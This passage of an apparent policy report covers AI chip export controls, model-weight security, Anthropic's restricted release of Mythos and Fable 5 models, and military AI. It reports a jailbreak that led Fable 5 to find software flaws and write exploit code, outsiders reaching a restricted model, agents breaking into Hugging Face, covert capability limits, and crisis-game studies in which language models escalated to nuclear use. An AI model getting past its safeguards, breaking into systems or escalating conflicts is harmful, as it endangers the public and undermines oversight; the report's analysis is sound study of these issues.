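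BIS also says that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. The October 2023 rules barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now interprets that phrase to include chips in a data centre where a Chinese company is the purchaser or uses more than 50% of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

The 50% test and the new TPP limit cover different arrangements. If a Malaysian data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company, the Chinese share is 60%, so BIS would say the chips have needed a licence since 2023, even though 600 H100s are below the new limit. If a data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to a Chinese company, the share is 10%, but the new limit applies.

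Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the past "contestable", and BIS's own guidance from May 2025 supports the companies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* shows that BIS then treated supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. So a company with a purely commercial customer could reasonably have concluded that the rental was legal.

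BIS has a better case on new shipments, because export law has long allowed it to restrict goods according to their use. Its case is hardest to make when a data centre that already owns its chips takes on a new tenant. The rule treats this as a transfer, although nobody has moved or sold the chips. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition they would break by continuing without a licence. Many will probably comply anyway, because a data centre that cannot get the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

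### Smuggling, prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because smugglers do not report their sales. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports about individual networks. The range is so wide that smuggling could double or halve without anyone being able to show it.

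The Justice and Commerce departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Commerce also claims that fines in export cases are 18 times what they were under Biden. These numbers show more effort, or at least bigger cases, but they are a poor measure of how many chips got through, since prosecutions rise both when enforcement improves and when smuggling grows.

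Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the most prominent suspect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in chip deals and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official chronology. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents and Singaporean authorities inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges in their statement of 17 November 2026.

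They issued that account two days after Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. She also cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad. Investigators need time to build a criminal case, and Megaspeed may have broken no law. But if a chip control is meant to gain months, an investigation lasting more than two years comes too late for the chips already delivered. This is the best argument for requiring sellers to check their customers before shipping.

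Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report that a data centre in Malaysia, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, is meant to supply a Chinese technology giant. BIS's decision on whether to license it will show how the agency interprets "case by case".

### How failure looks in trade data

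As American controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. The National Law Review article offers two explanations, which import figures alone cannot distinguish: local data centres were renting the chips to Chinese companies, and traders were sending some on to China.

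Electricity use can help show whether exported chips are where they should be. Suppose a country imports 100,000 H100s in a year, and each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Running them all takes 150 megawatts. If the country's data centres are using only 90 megawatts more than before, about 40,000 chips are unaccounted for. They may be in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection, or they may have been smuggled to Shenzhen, so inspectors should check. If the data centres are using the full 150 megawatts more, the chips are probably where they should be, and the remaining question is who rents them.

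Malaysia may soon provide such figures. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), from the little-known news site The Vanguard USA, reports that the country's trade minister wants data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The new rule should cause a measurable fall in chip imports by the five countries, apart from deliveries to American companies. If their imports fall by 50,000 chips and those of a few neighbours rise by 45,000, the rule has mostly diverted the trade. BIS can add countries to the list, and Commerce has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions. But each round of these measures takes months, and smugglers can evade it by using a new address.

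A Chinese developer's models can also be evidence that chip controls have failed. If a model seems to have required far more computing power than the developer's known chips could provide, the developer may have obtained other chips. But it may instead have found a more efficient method or copied someone else's model, and neither would be a failure of the controls.

### Safety, military and commercial aims

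BIS described its 2022 and 2023 rules as limits on China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". By December 2024 the aims had broadened to delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules*. The November 2026 rule also mentions hindering the training of advanced models, which Johnson links to fears about hacking and biological weapons. When it announced that rule, BIS also promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology.

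Of the aims of export controls, restricting military use of AI is the hardest to achieve by limiting access to large amounts of computing power. An army can train a model to recognise tanks in satellite photographs on a few dozen chips, and it gets priority for whatever chips the country has. Controls do more to slow the largest training runs.

Export controls could reduce AI risk in the same way. If fewer developers can train the most dangerous models, fewer can misuse them or lose control of them, and American developers may feel able to take more care. But the controls do not make anyone more careful with the chips they already have. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company that had as many chips as it could buy.

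Commercial aims sometimes conflict with the other two. Giving the Treasury a quarter of the H200's sale price does not make the chip safer, so the arrangement is hard to defend on safety grounds unless the chip was harmless enough to sell anyway. The exemption for recommender systems has a better justification because software that recommends products is not dangerous, but someone has to check that the chips are not also being used to train chatbots.

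### Time gained and Chinese self-reliance

The controls delay Chinese developers if they cannot replace the computing power they lose. Each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months of progress, according to the Institute for Progress estimate used earlier. The table applies that figure to different guesses about the share of computing power Chinese developers lose when they can no longer rent it abroad.

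| Share of computing power lost | Added delay | Added delay if Chinese chips replace half the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |
| One-third | 1.9 months | 0.9 months |
| One-half | 3.3 months | 1.3 months |

Closing the rental route might gain the United States roughly one to three months, or less if Chinese factories respond well. This gain is modest, but it matters because the whole lead is about seven months.

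Trump has made the opposing argument that China will make its own chips if America does not sell them. American estimates of Chinese output have been low. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C model in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. Huawei may miss that target, and its chips are weaker than Nvidia's best. If Kessler's figure was right, smuggling on the scale of the middle estimate for 2024 would have been worth more to Chinese developers than Huawei's entire 2025 output.

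The controls have surely encouraged Chinese investment in chips, because they guarantee local manufacturers customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. But allowing sales does not seem to stop that investment. When the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and then its H200, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them, and Nvidia said in February 2026 that it had yet to earn any revenue from licensed H200 sales to China. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry enough to turn down better chips, and supporters of sales have to explain why it would respond differently to the next offer.

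Chinese chip factories are held back most by a lack of equipment, which they cannot buy largely because of Dutch and Japanese export controls. While those controls hold, extra money can increase output only to a limited extent. If they fail, or Chinese engineers find a way around them, the United States will have created a competitor and lost its ability to restrict China's access to chips. Chip controls therefore make more sense if one expects the most dangerous AI within a few years rather than in twenty.

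### Chinese retaliation and the effect on talks

China has strong countermeasures because it dominates the supply of several minerals that American industry needs. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optical equipment and ammunition. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors and guided missiles. That autumn, as part of a trade truce, it suspended the mineral ban and its broadest rare-earth controls. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

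China's commerce ministry said on 17 November 2026 that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted with the remote access rule (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Two days later Xi Jinping received Trump warmly in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips and included a promise of more cooperation on AI. On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details.

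This counts against the claim that chip controls make talks impossible, but one friendly week is weak evidence. Beijing may have held back for tactical reasons. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who thinks Chinese officials blame the new curbs on divisions within the administration and see Trump as their best hope of stopping more. If so, they have a reason to stay polite to him while they prepare to retaliate against his government. The suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire in late November, so Beijing could retaliate without announcing anything new.

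## Controlling access to models and protecting them from theft

Officials can count chips because each one leaves a factory and has to travel to its buyer. A model is harder to track because its abilities can reach a rival in three ways. A thief can copy the weights. A customer can use the model over the internet, so that the developer is selling a service and only questions and answers cross the border. Or the customer can use distillation, which means saving enough of the model's answers to train another model on them.

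Models are easier to control in one respect, though, than chips, which keep working in China whatever the US government decides. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in an evening, as long as nobody else has the weights. Anthropic did so in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to block foreigners' access.

### Protecting the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 kinds of attack on a developer, including bribery and break-ins. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

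| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

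To use the scale, a developer first asks who would want to steal its model. Level 3 may be enough for a model mainly useful for fraud. A model that could give a state a military advantage needs level 4 or 5, because an intelligence service can spend a year on one target. RAND thought that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

Many defences reduce the number of ways to reach the file that holds a model's weights. A developer can keep its copies on a few closely watched machines, let fewer employees use those machines and require two people to approve any access. It can also limit how fast data leaves the machines. At one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte file of weights would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice.

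Developers publish little about how well they meet these standards. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This is roughly RAND's level 3, but with weaker protection against insiders. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels as targets for models with certain dangerous abilities, but these targets do not show how secure its models are now.

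The best-documented espionage case involved an insider. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. Ding took designs rather than model weights, and documents are so much smaller than a model that a limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him down.

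### Choosing who may use a dangerous ability

A developer with a dangerous new model can release it to everyone, offer it to vetted users or give it only to the government. Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. A full release would have helped defenders and attackers at the same time. Giving it only to the government would have let agencies secure their own networks, but companies and volunteers maintain most of the software that everyone depends on.

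Anthropic limited access to vetted users through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to its announcement, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. The participants were to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model.

The partners found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) counts 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers of open-source software, only 97 of which had a confirmed fix. At that pace, fixing the rest would take about two years. The pace will probably improve, since many repairs were still under way. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four to seven months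 on cyber tasks, so criminals may have similar abilities before many repairs are finished.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power utilities, water authorities and hospitals, according to ComplexDiscovery. More members can repair more software, but outsiders could gain access to the model through any of them. Suppose each member has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model. With 50 members, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 200 it is about 87%. Outsiders had already reached the restricted model in April, using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

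On 9 June Anthropic tried combining public and vetted release. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Whether the public release counts as releasing a dangerous ability depends on whether these safeguards work.

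### The directive of 12 June 2026

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

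At about 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m., commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

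The two sides disagree about what happened that day. David Sacks, giving the administration's account, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. An official told Fox Business that the company had brushed off the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says that it told the government about the release beforehand and had its approval. The accounts are partly compatible, because if Anthropic considered the flaw trivial, its response would have sounded dismissive to officials who saw the flaw as a weapon.

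The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. Officials had already asked Anthropic to cut off a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China, and the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If it was a major reason for the limits, officials were asking the company to solve a different problem from the one that worried them. Others suspected that the limits were retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use, but Sacks denied this.

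On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and no appeal process.

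### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, under BIS's regulations, lets the agency tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order covered foreigners inside the United States under the "deemed exports" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's home country.

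In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers separately whether the government can use export law to control a model's weights, its dangerous answers, and all use of it. The weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary for something like a cyberattack tool. A ban on all use is hardest to justify, because most answers are harmless and the Bureau of Industry and Security's old advice on remote computing counts against it.

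BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide on those grounds. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

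The US government has a stronger legal case against someone who sends model weights abroad than against someone whose model answers a Canadian's question. If Congress wants officials to be able to block this second kind of access, it should say so in a law, such as the Remote Access Security Act, which only the House has passed so far.

### Nationality as a test

Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Lutnick's order barred a British engineer repairing a hospital's software but not an American selling secrets to Beijing. It also added little protection against ordinary users in China, because Anthropic already blocked access from there. The spies a nationality check is meant to stop are the people most likely to get past it, because they can borrow an American's account or create a false American identity.

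Companies would also struggle to apply it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many people use a model without logging in to it, through a sales program or coding tool that passes their requests along. An American bank with one such tool and 50 foreign programmers would have to find out who sent each request.

Corporate ownership is a better test than individual nationality, but it can also be hard to apply. The South Korean company in question was SK Telecom, which earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The concern was its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large Chinese interests. But the chipmaker SK hynix belongs to the same group and had received Mythos in the same expansion. SK Telecom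 denies any ties to China.

The Commerce Department moved away from using nationality to decide who could have access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department's letter of 26 June let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. This is much closer to Glasswing's approach, because the government judged whether an organisation could be trusted with the model and let the organisation decide which employees needed it.

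### How much evidence to require

To judge a jailbreak, officials need to know what it lets an attacker do that he could not do already. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested this on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon had found using Fable 5, and every model tested could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the tests are right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence would not have denied it this particular ability.

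Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in that result, but outsiders gave it some support. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing Anthropic's position.

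The government's case is stronger than this suggests. A small hole in Fable 5's safeguards is more worrying than the same hole in a weaker model, because a larger hole would expose more dangerous abilities. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Some officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, which Anthropic flatly denies. The government has not published evidence that would settle the dispute.

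Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had carried out the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said no other department had to approve the letter. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties had already requested the technical evaluations and asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard.

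Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how much they add to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack they allow
- how easily someone can turn them into a real attack
- how easy they are to discover

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first item on the list, according to the company's own tests. The list is sensible, but someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

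Longer restrictions should also require stronger evidence. Officials may have to stop a model for two days based on a credible warning, because waiting for proof could be worse. By the end of those two days, they should have compared the model with others and told the developer what they found. Lutnick's order had no such deadline, and it kept Fable 5 from the public for more than two weeks.

### Distillation

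Distillation worries governments because a rival can do it without breaking into the developer's systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so many may have looked like those of keen programmers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month.

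Anthropic said that it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of their requests and information from other firms. Outsiders cannot check this without the underlying records. DeepSeek had denied a similar accusation in 2025, when it told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It acknowledged that R1's training data came from the web and could include text written by other companies' models. This earlier denial does not address the accusation about Claude.

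DeepSeek's research shows how well copying can work. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. Compared with 800,000 examples, 13 million exchanges is a lot, and 150,000 could still be useful for copying a narrow skill.

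But the smaller model had already learned language and general knowledge from an enormous amount of text. Distillation can improve such a model cheaply, but it is a poor substitute for building one. American developers also often hide their models' full reasoning, which leaves less to copy. The Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation gains China about 6.5 months is plausible, but it covers the whole industry and does not measure how much copying contributed to any one Chinese model.

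Commerce could argue that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to exporting it. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That is possible but laborious, and the deemed export rule does not cover sharing the running version. Whether or not the rule covers model access, developers can check who pays for accounts, limit suspicious bulk use and share warnings with competitors. Restricting access by nationality would help less, since anyone who can create 24,000 false accounts can probably register them under American identities.

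### The costs of secrecy

Foreign researchers do much of the work at American AI companies. Rozenshtein warns that barring them from a model could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worries the government. The critic Gary Marcus predicts that such orders would persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Few had done so by 2025, but these researchers did not yet have to worry about losing access to their own work. A company can protect its weights with less disruption by limiting who can copy the file, whatever their nationality, while letting far more of its staff use the model.

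Secrecy about a model's limits also makes outside research less reliable. If a model does badly on a test, a researcher needs to know whether it lacks the ability or a hidden restriction is limiting it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew covert restrictions on the model after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A developer can keep the details of its safeguards secret from attackers and still tell users when one has taken effect, as Anthropic now does when a classifier blocks a request.

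Defenders abroad were among those hurt most. The directive left allied governments wondering how far they could depend on American models. A hospital in Belgium may run the same software as one in Ohio, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software can use it against both. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 at the end of June, first for a set of American organisations, while it was still negotiating with the US government over access for its foreign partners.

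## Setting limits on military use

A government that denies a model to foreigners often wants it for its own armed forces. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, before the company and the government clashed over how the Pentagon could use them. Military use is hard for outsiders to limit because the government using the models also writes most of the rules and is watching what its rivals adopt.

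### How competition raises the risk

Competition makes it tempting to stop testing early. Suppose an army wants to be 95% sure that a targeting system makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 uses. It needs about 3,000 trials with no serious mistakes. If it stops after 300 because a rival is about to field a similar system, it can rule out only mistake rates above 1%. At a 1% rate, 10,000 uses in a war would bring about 100 serious mistakes. Trials on a test range can also miss failures that appear only when an enemy is trying to fool the sensors.

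A fast system leaves people less time to review each target it proposes. Five officers working eight hours each can spend 24 minutes on each of 100 proposed targets. If the system proposes 2,000, they have 72 seconds for each. An army could assign more officers or accept fewer targets, but accepting fewer would give up some of the speed it bought the system for. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. That gives those adversaries a reason to shorten their own reviews.

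People under pressure also tend to trust machines. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Liao warns that commanders may come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions people must make.

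These systems are most dangerous when both sides have them. If one side's system mistakes an exercise for an attack and responds within seconds, the other side's system may respond before either government can contact the other. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more missiles. He was right, but he needed a few minutes and the freedom to doubt the system. Liao notes that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, so the danger is plausible but poorly studied.

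### The military case for adoption

Armed forces have good reasons to automate some decisions. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would often be too slow. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, which makes the drone useless unless it can finish its mission alone. Using uncrewed vehicles also means that an army can lose a vehicle without losing a crew. Frightened and exhausted soldiers make terrible mistakes, so it is fair to compare automated systems with the people who would otherwise do the job.

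Language models could also help staff officers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is critical of such uses but lists the arguments for them, including that models can process more information and decide much faster than people.

The case for using military AI is strongest for narrow tasks with a clear aim and very little time, such as stopping a missile. It is weaker for advice on whether to widen a war, where an hour's delay usually does little harm but a mistake can do a great deal. The Pentagon plans to expand its use of drones and AI broadly. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that its head, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command for this purpose.

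### Language models in crisis games

Nobody can test a model's advice in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have models play governments in simulated ones. In an early study by Rivera and colleagues, eight fictional nations, all run by the same language model, interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran ten games for each combination of five models and three scenarios, and did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

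All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Nations kept building up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed. Nuclear strikes made up between 0% and 0.21% of the actions of the four models that had been through safety training, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 that had not. GPT-3.5 had the 0.21% rate, but it still averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per game because it took nearly 600 actions in each. The safety-trained GPT-4 and Claude 2 made none.

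Those models are long out of date. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more demanding test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, two models led nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

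At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The next table shows the share of each model's games in which that model reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's nuclear-level action with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large nuclear campaign in the other. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

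GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne suspects that its training created a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override, though he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI.

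### What the games cannot show

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so refusing to make concessions was partly good play. The models did not have to answer to voters, and no real people died. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, so the models did not choose all of the escalation. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games is a small sample.

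Without human players in the same game, it is also hard to say whether the models were unusually aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move US-China crisis. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The disagreements depended partly on which model the researchers used. A model's aggressiveness also changed with whether they asked it to write out a discussion between players or only to list the team's actions. The written discussions contained little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or preferences. Payne cites this study as evidence that models are much more aggressive than people, but its results are more mixed.

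The biggest gap is that the model plays a head of state, while an army is more likely to ask it to summarise intelligence or suggest targets than to run a war. Payne says that nobody proposes giving language models nuclear decisions. It therefore matters how the model's advice changes what people do. To find out, researchers could put groups of officers through the same crisis, give each group good advice, bad advice or none, and compare their decisions.

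Payne's deadline result is still useful to anyone who tests military models. A model that shows restraint in a trial without a deadline may not do so when told that time is running out, so testers should try both conditions.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, whose latest published version dates from January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo realistic testing. Senior officials must review most new weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before the weapons enter service. Some defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in an urgent case.

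The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force but does not define "appropriate". It does not ban any kind of weapon or require a person to approve each strike. The senior review it requires does not cover a language model that drafts a list of targets for an officer, although the officer may approve the list without much thought. Because the directive is department policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth can rewrite it without asking Congress, so the 2023 text may have changed. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and skills as the military adopts AI, but Congress has passed neither.

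International commitments are weaker. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) let officials compare practices, but their declarations are voluntary, and the two countries whose rivalry matters most, the United States and China, have stopped endorsing them. Both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country signed the third, in Spain in February 2026, which 35 of the 85 countries present supported.

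The United Nations talks, which could lead to binding law, concern weapons that choose and attack targets after someone activates them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that this person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. The laws of war already apply to such weapons, including the duty to tell civilians from combatants, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Governments have discussed one for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that covers mines and blinding lasers.

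The convention's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. Before it met, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. The conference gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions have merit, because governments agreed to develop an instrument without committing to be bound by it.

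About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

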